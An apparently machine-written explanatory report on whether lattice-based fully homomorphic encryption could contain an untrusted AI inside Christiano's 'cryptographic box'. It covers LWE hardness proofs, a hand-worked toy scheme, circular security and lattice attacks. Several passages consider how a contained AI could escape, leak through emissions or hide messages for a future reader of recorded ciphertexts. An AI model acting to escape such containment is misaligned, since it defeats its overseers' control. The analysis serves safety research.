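# Can lattice hardness assumptions be trusted against superhuman cryptanalysis?

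## What the encryption hides and the problem it rests on

Fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) lets anyone compute on ciphertexts, the encrypted forms of data, without the decryption key. The result is also encrypted, and only the key holder can read it. Most work on FHE is about privacy. For example, a hospital could send encrypted records to a rented server, let the server run an analysis, and decrypt the result itself. A much smaller literature uses FHE to protect the world from the program being run. Both uses are secure only while certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in spaces of many dimensions, take too much computation to solve. Cryptanalysts (those who try to break ciphers) have worked on these problems for decades, but until very recently all of them were human, and an AI system may become far better at the job.

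### Christiano's box

In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Paul Christiano (2010) imagined someone turning up with the design of a powerful AI, which he called Hal, that nobody had good reason to trust. Unplugging the network cable would not isolate Hal, because a running computer gives off heat and electromagnetic radiation, and Christiano found it hard to say what a superintelligence could do with such a channel. He proposed encrypting Hal's source code and all the data it would read, then running the program homomorphically. The machine needs only public keys for this, and the operator keeps the decryption key elsewhere.

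A cryptographic box is a set-up in which an untrusted program runs entirely under homomorphic encryption while the decryption key is kept away from the machine. An onlooker may record everything physical about the machine, including its power draw, timing, radio signals, heat and even the full contents of its memory, which this report together calls its emissions. The onlooker finds only ciphertexts and the by-products of arithmetic on them.

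Running Hal is useful only if the operator eventually decrypts some output. In Christiano's protocol, Hal writes its answer (the code of a second, safer AI) to an encrypted output channel. The operator destroys Hal, runs an automatic test on the still-encrypted answer, and decrypts a single bit, pass or fail. If the answer passes, the second AI also runs under encryption, and the operator decrypts only its output. Christiano later conceded that such a test is probably very hard to build, and suggested more modest uses, such as solving problems whose answers a computer can check.

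One commenter objected that containing something so clever is too difficult and that the designers would inevitably miss something. Christiano replied that the weak point was the test, not the quarantine. If he proved that the quarantine works, he said, it would work unless his computational assumptions were wrong. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023), a later attempt at the same project, acknowledges that every homomorphic scheme its author knows of for classical computers depends on such an assumption, and *A solution to cryptographic boxes for unfriendly AI* (2026) abandons homomorphic encryption for this reason. Homomorphic encryption is also slow. *FHE can't save us* (2024) reports that it slows computation by a factor of between a thousand and a million, and that multiplying two encrypted 32-bit integers takes about nine seconds. This is a strong reason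 to doubt that anyone will build the box for a large AI system, but it doesn't affect whether the box would contain the system.

### What the encryption promises

An FHE scheme consists of four procedures: key generation, encryption, decryption and evaluation. Key generation produces a secret key, a public key and usually some public evaluation keys. Evaluation takes a function f and ciphertexts of some messages, and produces a ciphertext of f applied to those messages. This ciphertext must be no bigger than f's output requires, however complicated f is. Otherwise the machine could return the original ciphertexts along with f, and leave the key holder to decrypt them and compute f.

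Addition and multiplication are enough to compute any f. Adding encrypted bits acts as an XOR gate, multiplying them acts as an AND gate, and every Boolean circuit can be built from these two gates and a constant 1 (Kun, 2024). Programmers have implemented an entire processor architecture this way. The machine can therefore run a fixed circuit that interprets programs, with the program itself included in the encrypted data.

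The fixed circuit limits what an onlooker can learn. An ordinary computer skips the branch it does not need and fetches only the memory cell it wants, which reveals something about the data. A homomorphic machine has no access to the decrypted branch condition, so it computes both branches and combines the results. It also accesses every memory cell the program might need and runs each loop for a number of rounds the operator set in advance. The pattern of activity is therefore the same whatever the program does. The onlooker learns the program's size and how long the operator let it run, but not, for instance, whether it finished early and sat idle.

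The formal security goal is semantic security, and its standard definition is a game. An attacker picks two messages of equal length. A referee chooses one at random, encrypts it and gives the attacker the ciphertext. The attacker then guesses which message was encrypted. The attacker's advantage is the amount by which the chance of a correct guess exceeds one half. A scheme is semantically secure if no feasible attacker has more than a negligible advantage. Encryption must be randomised to meet this definition, since otherwise the attacker could encrypt both messages and compare the results with the ciphertext.

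The definition lets the attacker choose the messages, so it covers a case that matters for a box. An accomplice outside may have written the program inside, and may share any code with it.

### From emissions back to ciphertexts

Semantic security is a statement about ciphertexts, not about radio waves. The step from one to the other is short, and goes like this.

1. Evaluation is a public procedure. Its inputs are ciphertexts c and evaluation keys k. No plaintext and no secret key ever enters the machine.
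2. The emissions are therefore a function of c, k and some physical noise r, such as drifting temperature or ripple in the power supply. The noise has no connection with the plaintext.
3. Suppose an observer could tell from the emissions whether the box was running Hal or an equally long program that adds up random numbers, and was right 60% of the time.
4. Then an attacker in the semantic security game could choose those two programs as the messages, load the ciphertext into an identical machine, record its emissions, show the recording to the observer and repeat the observer's guess. The attacker would also be right 60% of the time, and the scheme would not be semantically secure.

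The observer need not be a person. Christiano argued that if running Hal changed the outside world in any computationally detectable way, the outside world would itself be a way to tell ciphertexts apart. The same argument applies to a program that tries to flip bits in neighbouring memory or modulate the fan speed.

The argument's guarantee weakens as the computation grows. If the scheme encrypts each bit separately and the program fills N ciphertexts, the attacker's advantage against the whole can be up to N times the advantage against one bit. With 2^40 ciphertexts (about a trillion) and an advantage of 2^−80 per bit, the total is still at most 2^−40. The attacker in step 4 also has to run the whole box. A box that performs 10^20 operations a second for a year performs about 2^91 of them, so the argument yields a contradiction only if the underlying problem resists attackers with at least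 that much computing power. It therefore works for a scheme that takes 2^128 operations to break but not for one that takes 2^90, whatever equipment the observer has. The evaluation keys also normally include an encryption of the secret key itself, so the argument needs the extra assumption that publishing this encryption is harmless, which is called circular security.

The argument does not cover key generation, encryption or decryption, because each handles the plaintext or the key in the clear. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* gives the example of Bell Telephone's 131-B2 machine, which encrypted messages for the US Army and Navy with a one-time pad. In 1943 a researcher at Bell Labs noticed that an oscilloscope across the laboratory spiked whenever the machine combined message and key, and that the message could be read from the spikes. The one-time pad's security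 proof was correct, but it applies only to attackers who see nothing except the ciphertext. The 131-B2 leaked during encryption, however, and a box's evaluation step never combines a message with a key in the clear. Christiano had the same worry about computations that involve the secret key, and suggested doing them on a quantum computer or, as a more extreme precaution, destroying the key.

The argument also does not cover the output. Encryption no longer protects whatever the operator decrypts and reads, and some attacks recover keys from released outputs.

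### Lattices and Learning With Errors

The belief that the ciphertexts are hard to tell apart rests on the difficulty of certain lattice problems. The sums of whole-number multiples of the vectors (14, 9) and (19, 13) form a lattice, and the two vectors are a basis for it. Any lattice of two or more dimensions has many bases, and (1, 3) and (4, 1) generate the same points as the first pair. The shortest vector problem (SVP) is to find a shortest nonzero vector of a lattice, or one within some factor of the shortest length, given any basis. In this example the answer is (1, 3), which equals 3·(19, 13) − 4·(14, 9). A two-dimensional problem like this can be solved by hand, but in several hundred dimensions, with a basis of long and nearly parallel vectors, the known methods need an astronomical amount of computation.

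Current FHE schemes do not use SVP directly. They use Learning With Errors (LWE), which Oded Regev introduced in 2005; the revised version of the paper is Regev (2024), *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography*. Choose a modulus q, a secret vector s of n numbers and a random matrix A with n columns and rather more rows, all with entries modulo q. Choose also a vector e of small random errors. Publish A and

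b = As + e mod q.

The search version of the problem is to find s. The decision version is to tell such a pair (A, b) from a pair in which b is purely random. Regev showed that, for suitable moduli, an efficient method for either version gives an efficient method for the other.

Without the errors, Gaussian elimination recovers s from n independent equations. But elimination adds and subtracts equations, so their errors accumulate. Regev works this out for the simplest case, where q = 2 and each equation has a fixed chance of being wrong. Isolating one bit of the secret takes a combination of about n equations, and the guess is right with probability only 1/2 + 2^−Θ(n), so an attacker would have to repeat the procedure exponentially many times to get a reliable answer.

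The vectors that equal A times an integer vector, modulo q, form a lattice. The public vector b lies near a point of this lattice, at a distance equal to the length of e, and anyone who finds that nearest point can compute s. *Prepping for post-quantum* (Patton and Schwabe, 2025) similarly describes the decision problem as telling points close to a lattice from points far away. Regev also gave a reduction linking LWE to the hardest instances of certain lattice problems.

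### One bit, encrypted by hand

Let q = 101, and let the secret be s = (3, 5). To encrypt a bit m, pick two random numbers a₁ and a₂ and a small error e between −2 and 2, and compute

b = 3a₁ + 5a₂ + 2e + m mod 101.

The ciphertext is the triple (a₁, a₂, b). Doubling the error makes it even, so the message is the parity of what remains after subtracting the terms that involve the secret. The doubling does not weaken security when q is odd, because anyone can undo it by multiplying the equation by the inverse of 2 modulo q.

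To encrypt a 1 with a = (40, 63) and e = 2, we first compute the secret part, 3·40 + 5·63 = 435, which is 31 modulo 101. Then b is 31 + 4 + 1 = 36. The key holder decrypts by subtracting 31 from b, which leaves 5. Since 5 is odd, the bit was 1. A second encryption of 1, with a = (17, 88) and e = 1, gives b = 90 and leaves a remainder of 3. These remainders, 5 and 3, are the noise in the two ciphertexts.

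An attacker who sees (40, 63, 36) and (17, 88, 90) and ignores the errors can solve two equations in two unknowns, but the result is s = (9, 67), not the true secret (3, 5). The attacker can instead guess the remainders. Each has ten possible values, from −4 to 5, so there are 100 combinations to try, and a few more ciphertexts would show which is right. *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) gives the general count: with r possible errors and a secret of k entries, this naive search has r^k cases. For r = 10 and k = 700, that is 10^700. Real attacks are far faster than this search, so the figure does not measure security.

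Semantic security follows directly from the decision version of LWE. If a₁, a₂ and 3a₁ + 5a₂ + 2e look like three random numbers to the attacker, then adding m to the third leaves a number that looks just as random, and the attacker learns nothing about m from the ciphertext. Regev's method lets other people encrypt by publishing a list of encryptions of zero. A sender adds up a random selection of them and then adds the message.

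Anyone can add the two ciphertexts without the key. Adding them entry by entry modulo 101 gives (57, 50, 25). Decryption subtracts 3·57 + 5·50, which is 17 modulo 101, and leaves noise of 5 + 3 = 8. Because 8 is even, the result is 0, the XOR of 1 and 1.

Multiplication is messier. Write each ciphertext as an expression in the unknown secret, 36 − 40x − 63y and 90 − 17x − 88y, and multiply the two out modulo 101:

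8 + 30x + 50y + 74x² + 46xy + 90y².

At x = 3 and y = 5 this comes to 15, the product of 5 and 3. Since 15 is odd, it decrypts to 1, the AND of 1 and 1. But the ciphertext has grown from three numbers to six. Schemes of this type shrink it again using evaluation keys, which contain encryptions of the products of the secret's entries (here 9, 15 and 25).

Noise limits this computation because decryption works only while the noise stays between −50 and 50. Multiplying the result by the first ciphertext once more makes the noise 15·5 = 75, which wraps around to −26. Since −26 is even, decryption returns 0 instead of the correct answer, 1. In general, if fresh noise has size at most B, a sum of k ciphertexts has noise up to kB, and L successive rounds of multiplication can raise it to B^(2^L). With B = 5 and ten rounds, q would need about 2,400 bits. If a scheme scales ciphertexts down between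 rounds, the required number of bits grows roughly in proportion to L. Bootstrapping allows computations of any length. The machine runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using the encrypted secret key, and obtains a new ciphertext of the same bit with less noise, as *TFHE-SBC* (2025) describes. This is the step that requires circular security.

Computing on ciphertexts requires a large modulus-to-noise ratio (q divided by the size of the errors), and LWE gets easier as this ratio rises. FHE designers compensate by using a larger dimension n than ordinary encryption would need.

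### Rings and modules

Plain LWE uses a fully random matrix A, which takes a lot of space. Ring-LWE reduces this by building the matrix from polynomials. The secret, the errors and the public values are all polynomials with n coefficients, multiplied modulo X^n + 1, where n is usually a power of two. Multiplying by X shifts each coefficient one place along and moves the last one to the front with its sign flipped. For n = 4, a polynomial with coefficients a₀ to a₃ becomes a 4-by-4 block in which each column is the previous one shifted in this way. The n coefficients of one polynomial therefore replace n² random entries, and fast multiplication methods also reduce the computation.

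Module-LWE lies in between. Its matrix is a small grid of such polynomials, with k in each row; k is the module rank, and n is the ring degree. Patton and Schwabe give the example of ML-KEM-768, the most widely used variant of an American standard for agreeing on encryption keys, where n = 256 and k = 3. Nine polynomials, or 2,304 numbers, replace a random 768-by-768 matrix with 589,824 entries. Ring-LWE is the case k = 1, and plain LWE is the case n = 1, where k is the dimension. Cryptographers call the lattices of plain LWE unstructured and the others structured.

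The main FHE schemes sit differently on this scale.

| Scheme | Computes on | Underlying problem |
|---|---|---|
| BGV | integers modulo a small number | Ring-LWE in practice; its designers also gave a plain LWE version |
| BFV | integers modulo a small number | Ring-LWE |
| CKKS | approximate real or complex numbers | Ring-LWE |
| TFHE | single bits and small integers | plain LWE for the data, Ring-LWE or Module-LWE for the bootstrapping keys |
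| GSW | single bits | plain LWE in the original; TFHE uses a ring or module version |

*A Tutorial Introduction to Lattice-based Cryptography and Homomorphic Encryption* (2022) states that the security of BFV rests solely on Ring-LWE. TFHE also depends on a structured problem, even though its data ciphertexts are plain LWE, because its public bootstrapping keys contain the plain LWE secret encrypted under a ring or module key. Anyone who breaks the structured problem can recover that secret without breaking plain LWE. A box that avoids structured lattices would have to use the plain LWE forms of GSW or BGV throughout, which would be slower and use more memory.

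That choice has looked less like excessive caution since 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published a new quantum algorithm. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) reports that the algorithm applies to some variants of Ring-LWE and Module-LWE but not to unstructured lattices.

### An observer better than any human

Security levels for lattice schemes reflect the best attacks that people have found. That makes them an awkward measure for a box, which is built because people expect AI systems more capable than their makers. The danger is a system outside the box, which might be a rival's AI or a later model with access to old recordings. The program inside sees only its own plaintext world, not the ciphertexts or the randomness that went into them. There is already some evidence of this danger. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes how its model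 Mythos worked for 60 hours on HAWK, a candidate digital signature standard that had come through two years of expert review, and improved the best known attack enough to halve the effective key strength. HAWK rests on a different lattice problem from LWE, so the result does not carry over directly, but it shows that two years of human review can miss a large improvement.

Patton and Schwabe also warn that someone can store internet traffic today and decrypt it once a large enough quantum computer exists, and Exame's *Claude descobre como atacar (em teoria) a criptografia do futuro* (2026) relays the same warning from NIST, the US standards institute. Someone could do the same with a recording of a box. Christiano's protocol requires destroying Hal, but this destroys only the copy on the machine. If someone kept the ciphertexts and the scheme is broken twenty years later, they can read everything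 Hal computed, including anything it wrote for such a reader. Moving to a stronger scheme in the meantime protects only later runs. The parameters therefore have to withstand all cryptanalysis developed while recordings may survive.

An observer who has only heat or radio signals might not be able to read the plaintext even after breaking LWE. Reading it from the evaluation step requires breaking LWE, unless circular security fails or the implementation has a fault, but the observer also has to recover the ciphertexts from a noisy signal. A small misreading can change the decrypted result. In the toy scheme, misreading 63 as 64 in the first ciphertext changes the remainder from 5 to 0 and the decrypted bit from 1 to 0. Other encodings tolerate small misreadings, and a machine that handles the same ciphertext many times gives the observer many chances to average out the noise, so it is hard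 to say how much protection the noise adds.

It adds no protection against an observer who copies the memory or intercepts the encrypted program on its way to the machine. Evaluation is a public procedure and, in most schemes, deterministic. An attacker who has the initial ciphertexts and evaluation keys, and who can break the encryption, can therefore repeat the entire run on their own computer and decrypt it at any step.

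## What has been proved about the hardness of Learning With Errors

Nobody has proved that LWE is hard, and such a proof would also show that P does not equal NP. P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. A computer can check a proposed LWE secret in polynomial time by substituting it into the equations and seeing whether the errors are small, so if P equalled NP, it could also solve LWE in polynomial time.

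Cryptographers have reductions rather than an unconditional proof of hardness. A reduction turns any fast algorithm for one problem into a fast algorithm for another, so if the second problem is hard, the first must be too.

### From every lattice to random equations

A key generator picks its LWE instance at random, so security requires typical instances to be hard. Many problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average. Regev proved in 2005 that an efficient algorithm for random LWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for two approximate problems, GapSVP and SIVP, on every n-dimensional lattice. Random LWE is therefore hard if either problem is hard for quantum computers in the worst case. GapSVP is the problem of deciding whether the shortest nonzero lattice vector has length at most d or more than γd, for a given d. SIVP is the problem of finding n linearly independent lattice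 vectors, the longest of which is at most γ times the minimum possible length.

The approximation factor γ is about n/α, ignoring logarithmic terms, where α is the size of the errors divided by q. In other words, γ is n times the modulus-to-noise ratio. The theorem also requires errors of size at least 2√n. The reduction works in rounds:

1. Take any lattice L and a large collection of random vectors from it. At first these are exponentially longer than necessary, and a classical algorithm called LLL makes it easy to produce them.
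2. The dual of L is the lattice of points whose inner product with every vector of L is a whole number. Suppose x lies close to an unknown dual point w. For each random vector v, the inner product of x and v is a whole number plus a small error. In coordinates modulo q, this is an LWE equation: v supplies the random coefficients, and w is the secret. The LWE algorithm therefore finds w.
3. A quantum computer prepares a superposition of points near the dual lattice. It uses the method from step 2 to erase the record of which dual point each one came from. A Fourier transform then turns the result into a superposition of vectors of L, and measuring it gives a vector less than half as long as those in step 1.
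4. Repeat from step 2 with the shorter vectors. After a number of rounds proportional to n, they are short enough to solve both problems.

The equations in step 2 are random no matter how awkward the lattice is. The bound on the errors comes from step 3, where each round multiplies the length by √n divided by the error size.

Regev's encryption scheme needs a modulus-to-noise ratio slightly above √n, so γ is about n^1.5. FHE needs much larger ratios. For n = 32,768, an 880-bit modulus and errors of ordinary size, γ is about 2^890, or roughly n^59. Lattice problems get easier as γ grows, so FHE relies on a stronger assumption than ordinary lattice encryption.

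In *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, Chen (2024) announced a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for LWE with certain polynomial modulus-to-noise ratios, but withdrew the claim the same month. Had it held, Regev's reduction would have extended the algorithm to approximating GapSVP and SIVP on all lattices within a factor of about n^4.5. According to the abstract, not even a subexponential quantum algorithm was previously known for these problems at any polynomial factor.

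An algorithm for a few special lattices would not undermine the case for LWE's hardness. One reply in the mailing-list thread *An Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems Achieving Subexponential Approximation Factor* makes this point about a polynomial-time method for a small class of lattices. The reductions cover all lattices, so the hard ones still support LWE.

But this support is only as strong as the belief that hard lattices exist. Regev wrote that the only evidence for the conjecture that they are hard even for quantum computers was that nobody knew a quantum algorithm that beat the classical ones. If forced to guess, he would say the conjecture was true. He also pointed out that, by the same theorem, an efficient algorithm for LWE would disprove it.

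### Reductions without a quantum computer

Because step 3 is quantum, a classical algorithm for LWE would give only a quantum algorithm for lattice problems. LWE could therefore be easy for classical computers even if GapSVP is hard for them. In 2009 Chris Peikert removed the quantum step for GapSVP, but his reduction needs a modulus of about 2^(n/2), far larger than practical schemes use at the same dimension.

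In 2013, Brakerski, Langlois, Peikert, Regev and Stehlé reduced the modulus to polynomial size by increasing the dimension. Their reduction turns an LWE instance in dimension k with a modulus of k/2 bits into one with a small modulus and about k²/2 unknowns. LWE in dimension n is therefore at least as hard as lattice problems in dimension about √n. For n = 1,024, these lattices have around 32 dimensions, and a laptop can find their shortest vectors almost instantly. The theorem still rules out a polynomial-time classical algorithm for LWE if GapSVP has none, but it gives no assurance that LWE is hard at n = 1,024.

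FHE schemes also depart from the original problem by using small secrets, often with every entry equal to −1, 0 or 1. FBK's *Appendix* lists an equivalence between ordinary LWE and a version with a short secret. The standard proof applies to secrets whose entries are drawn from the same distribution as the errors. For secrets with entries of only 0 and 1, the 2013 paper gives a reduction that requires increasing the dimension by a factor of about log q, which FHE designers do not normally do.

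### What the ring and module theorems cover

According to CORDIS, the EU's research database, every proposal for standardising fully homomorphic encryption relies on lattice problems. Most schemes use structured lattices, which may be easier to attack, and their security reductions also start from problems on structured lattices.

Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev proved in 2010 that an efficient algorithm for Ring-LWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximate SVP on every ideal lattice of the ring. An ideal lattice consists of the coefficient vectors of an ideal, which is a set of polynomials closed under addition and under multiplication by any polynomial in the ring. This gives the lattice a symmetry, since multiplying by X turns each of its vectors into another. Langlois and Stehlé later proved the corresponding result for Module-LWE and module lattices, whose vectors consist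 of several polynomials. Neither theorem covers lattices in general, so an attacker could break Ring-LWE completely without learning anything about plain LWE.

An algorithm for plain LWE, however, does break Ring-LWE if the attacker has enough samples. The attacker keeps one of the n equations from each Ring-LWE sample and discards the rest. The remaining equations have independent random coefficients, so they are a plain LWE instance with the same secret.

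The 2012 version of the ring theorem paper claims "very strong hardness guarantees", but the proof assumes that worst-case problems on ideal lattices are hard. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) disputes this assumption, arguing that researchers have made so much progress in attacking ideal lattices that no expert would now recommend them as a foundation. If this is right, the theorem remains true but gives little reassurance. Ring-LWE could still be secure, because the lattice an attacker gets from its samples is a module lattice of rank two or more, and an algorithm for ideal lattices doesn't automatically work on it.

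In 2017, Albrecht and Deo showed that Ring-LWE with modulus q^k is at least as hard as Module-LWE with rank k and modulus q, apart from some growth in the noise. FHE uses large moduli, so the hardness of module lattice problems gives some support for the hardness of its version of Ring-LWE. That support is also weaker now that Anthropic's quantum algorithm applies to some module problems.

### Why P ≠ NP is not enough

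A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. If breaking LWE were NP-hard, the security of FHE would need little more than P ≠ NP, at least against attackers who must succeed on every instance. Lattice problems are NP-hard when the approximation factor is small enough. Wan (2026), in *NP-hardness of SVP in Euclidean Space*, proved this for exact SVP without the random choices that Ajtai's 1998 proof needed. Hair and Sahai (2026), in *Deterministic Hardness of Approximation For SVP in all Finite ℓp Norms*, reached a factor of 2^((log n)^(1−o(1))), which grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, assuming that subexponential algorithms cannot solve every problem in NP. This assumption is weaker than the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so OpenAI's refutation of that hypothesis does not by itself undermine their result.

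More is known about the closest vector problem (CVP), which is to find the lattice point nearest a target. CVP is at least as hard as SVP with the same factor, so a hardness proof for CVP need not apply to SVP. In 2003 Dinur, Kindler, Raz and Safra proved that CVP is NP-hard within an almost-polynomial factor. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) included the first proof that CVP is NP-hard within a fixed power of n, n^(1/400). According to MathWorld, the reduction is direct and avoids the PCP theorem, a result about checking proofs by reading only a few of their symbols.

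In dimension 1,024, n^(1/400) is only about 1.017, so the theorem is about finding answers within 2% of the best. Later results soon raised the exponent. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026), a talk from 16 August, presents OpenAI's theorem, checked by computer in the proof language Lean, that CVP is NP-hard to approximate within a factor of N^c for every fixed c below 1/2. *Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector within n^(1/2−ε) and Binary Nearest Codeword* (Song, 2026) proves hardness for the same range of exponents by a deterministic reduction, with n as the lattice rank.

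These results come very close to a barrier that Goldreich and Goldwasser found in the late 1990s. They studied how a prover could convince a sceptic that a target t is far from every lattice point. The sceptic secretly flips a coin, then picks a random lattice point on heads or a random lattice point shifted by t on tails. The sceptic moves the point a random amount within a small ball and asks the prover how the coin landed. If t is far from the lattice, the balls around the two sets of points do not overlap, so the prover can always answer. If t is close, many balls overlap and the prover must sometimes guess. The sceptic catches a false claim often enough once the approximation factor reaches about √(n/log n). If CVP were NP-hard at that factor, the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of complexity classes above NP, would collapse, which most complexity theorists think is very unlikely.

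Aharonov and Regev showed that a written certificate can replace the interactive proof at an approximation factor of C√n, for some constant C. Both "near" and "far" answers then have short proofs, so the problem is in NP ∩ coNP. If it were NP-hard at that factor, NP would equal coNP.

| Approximation factor | Value at n = 1,024 | What is known |
|---|---|---|
| n^(1/400) | 1.017 | CVP is NP-hard (OpenAI, 1 August 2026) |
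| n^0.49 | 29.9 | CVP is NP-hard (OpenAI's Lean theorem; Song) |
| √n | 32 | up to a constant, both problems are in NP ∩ coNP |
| n^1.5 | 32,768 | the smallest factor, roughly, behind Regev's encryption |
| 2^(n/2) | 2^512 | polynomial-time algorithms exist |

NP-hardness results for CVP now cover approximation factors of n^c for every fixed c below 1/2, and a factor of n^(1/2) is above the Goldreich–Goldwasser barrier. The factors in between, such as √n/log n, eventually exceed every such n^c but stay below the barrier. This leaves almost no room to prove more about CVP by NP-hardness alone.

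Encryption needs lattice problems to be hard at approximation factors of n^1.5 or more, which are beyond the barrier, where the problems are in NP ∩ coNP. A proof of hardness there would almost certainly have to start from something other than P ≠ NP, although problems in NP ∩ coNP are not necessarily easy (the decision version of integer factoring is also in this class). The survey *The Complexity of the Shortest Vector Problem* observes that a proof that GapSVP is sufficiently hard to approximate would prove lattice-based cryptography secure. At very large factors, lattice problems are easy. Ren, Binder and Kosaian (2024), in *Babai's Nearest Plane Algorithm*, formally verified a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates CVP within a factor of 2^(n/2).

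OpenAI's theorem does not directly support the hardness of LWE, because it concerns the hardest targets on the hardest lattices, while an LWE target lies unusually close to its lattice.

### The reductions at real key sizes

Chatterjee, Koblitz, Menezes and Sarkar objected in 2016 that Regev's reduction is far too loose to support any key size in use. The reduction calls the LWE algorithm many times and does further work, and for n = 1,024 they put the total loss at around 2^500. If someone broke LWE at this size in 2^128 operations, the reduction would give a lattice algorithm that takes more than 2^600 operations. Known classical methods can already find the shortest vector exactly in about 2^300 operations, so the break would not contradict current beliefs about how hard lattice problems are.

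Practical parameters also fail the theorem's conditions. On Regev's scale, the theorem requires errors of size 64 at n = 1,024 and 362 at n = 32,768, while FHE libraries typically use 8 at every dimension. The condition matters beyond the proof, because an algebraic attack exploits errors below √n when the attacker has enough samples.

Joel Gärtner responded to the looseness objection in 2023 by tightening the reduction and working out parameters that it supports, but these are much larger than those of ordinary LWE schemes. In their 2009 survey of lattice cryptography, Micciancio and Regev had defended the reductions on different grounds, arguing that a worst-case proof shows that the design has no fundamental flaw, even if nobody uses the proof to choose key sizes. Without such a proof, the random instances might all fall into some easy class that nobody had noticed.

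This defence is reasonable, but it protects a box against only one kind of discovery, a polynomial-time algorithm for plain LWE at all sizes. Such an algorithm would also be a quantum breakthrough on every lattice, which people have sought for a long time. No reduction rules out an attack that reduces the work needed to break one parameter set from 2^128 operations to 2^90, and such an attack would be enough to undermine the argument about emissions for a large box.

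### Circular security

Even a perfect proof that LWE is hard would not by itself prove bootstrapping secure, because bootstrapping requires an encryption of the secret key under that same key. Semantic security is defined for messages the attacker chooses, and an attacker who does not know the key cannot choose it as a message, so the definition does not cover this case.

A semantically secure scheme can become insecure when it encrypts its own secret key. For example, any semantically secure public-key scheme can be modified to output the message unencrypted when the message is the secret key. The encryption procedure can recognise the key by checking whether the message decrypts a few test ciphertexts. The modified scheme is still semantically secure, because an attacker who could trigger the rule would already have the key, but publishing an encryption of the key reveals it. FHE schemes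 often encrypt keys one bit at a time, which prevents this particular failure. However, in 2017 Goyal, Koppula and Waters used LWE to construct a secret-key scheme that encrypts single bits securely and still fails when it encrypts its own key. Both schemes were built to fail, so they do not show that any FHE scheme in use is weak.

For plain LWE, part of the assumption can be proved. In the toy scheme with q = 101 and secret (3, 5), an encryption of 0 with a = (40, 63) and e = 2 is (40, 63, 35). Subtracting 1 from the first number gives (39, 63, 35). The key holder then finds a remainder of 7, which is the first entry of the secret, 3, plus the doubled error, 4. Anyone can therefore turn an encryption of 0 into an encryption of a secret entry, so publishing an encryption of a secret entry reveals nothing. Applebaum, Cash, Peikert and Sahai turned this observation into a security proof in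 2009. But FHE evaluation keys also contain encryptions of products of secret entries or other encodings of the key, which the subtraction trick does not produce.

An operator can avoid the assumption with a chain of keys. The machine receives the first secret key encrypted under the second, the second under the third, and so on, and moves to the next key at each bootstrapping layer. No key is encrypted under itself, so ordinary semantic security suffices. The operator of a box already fixes the running time in advance, and so could prepare a chain of the right length. But the chain grows with the length of the run. If each evaluation key takes 50 megabytes, a run with a trillion successive layers needs 50 exabytes of keys.

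### Anthropic's three papers on unstructured lattices

Anthropic's release of 30 November 2026 contained three papers besides the one on its quantum algorithm. *Anthropic действительно совершили прорыв в криптографии, но это не взлом RSA* (2026) reports that these three establish further links between lattice problems and strengthen the theoretical basis of unstructured schemes. MeriTalk reports that the papers in the release as a whole show how solving one lattice problem can help solve another, and refine estimates of how well existing techniques work. Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Lean proofs of the main claims were also published.

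Links of this kind are reductions, like Regev's. If an algorithm for problem B would also solve problem A, then every failed attempt on A is evidence that B is hard. This is a reason to trust plain LWE more, although it does not make any known attack slower. The link also helps attackers, who can now attack A by looking for an algorithm for B. Better estimates of existing techniques instead reduce the risk that designers have misjudged known attacks.

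*AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by thezvi, reproduces the statements that accompanied the release. Anthropic wrote that the three papers raised its overall confidence in unstructured lattices. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, agreed that the findings strengthened the theory. It also noted that Anthropic had not found a better classical attack on any mainstream lattice scheme, or a better quantum attack on an unstructured one, and called this "meaningful evidence" for the post-quantum security of mainstream unstructured schemes.

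The failure to find an attack on plain LWE carries some weight because the same research programme found a new attack on structured lattices, so it was evidently capable of finding one. How much weight depends on how thoroughly the models searched. A report of "no improvement" after several months of searching would justify much more trust than the same report after a few days. The review group asked AI companies to publish what they attempted, which systems resisted and how much effort went into each.

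## How the best general attacks on LWE work

The best general attacks on LWE turn it into a search for short lattice vectors. Anthropic's models failed to improve on these attacks. They ignore ring and module structure, so they work on plain LWE, Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. They are still the fastest attacks on the structured versions at practical key sizes. Anthropic's new quantum algorithm is "dramatically slower" at those sizes, according to a company statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026).

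Two other families of attack avoid lattices. The Arora–Ge attack removes the errors by turning each noisy equation into a polynomial equation of higher degree, and the BKW algorithm combines samples to cancel unknowns. Both usually need more samples than an encryption scheme gives out, as Guo and Johansson point out in *Faster Dual Lattice Attacks for Solving LWE with applications to CRYSTALS* (2021). Security levels are therefore almost always based on how much computation lattice reduction requires.

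### Reducing a basis

Lattice reduction takes a basis of long, nearly parallel vectors and returns a basis of the same lattice whose vectors are shorter and closer to perpendicular. This is easy in two dimensions. With the earlier basis (14, 9) and (19, 13), subtracting the first vector from the second gives (5, 4). Subtracting three times (5, 4) from (14, 9) gives (−1, −3), and adding twice that vector to (5, 4) gives (3, −2). No further step of this kind shortens either vector, and (−1, −3) is a shortest vector of the lattice.

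The LLL algorithm, which Arjen Lenstra, Hendrik Lenstra and László Lovász published in 1982, applies similar steps to neighbouring pairs of basis vectors in any dimension. It runs in polynomial time, but as the dimension grows, the vectors it finds get longer relative to the lattice's shortest vectors. Quanta Magazine's *Celebrated Cryptography Algorithm Gets an Upgrade* (2023) describes a much faster algorithm of the same type. A faster version still doesn't break LWE, because the vectors it returns are far too long.

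BKZ finds shorter vectors by working on blocks of β basis vectors instead of pairs:

1. Run LLL on the whole basis.
2. Take the first β vectors, find a shortest vector of the lattice they generate, and put it at the front of the block. Use LLL to remove the vector that is now redundant.
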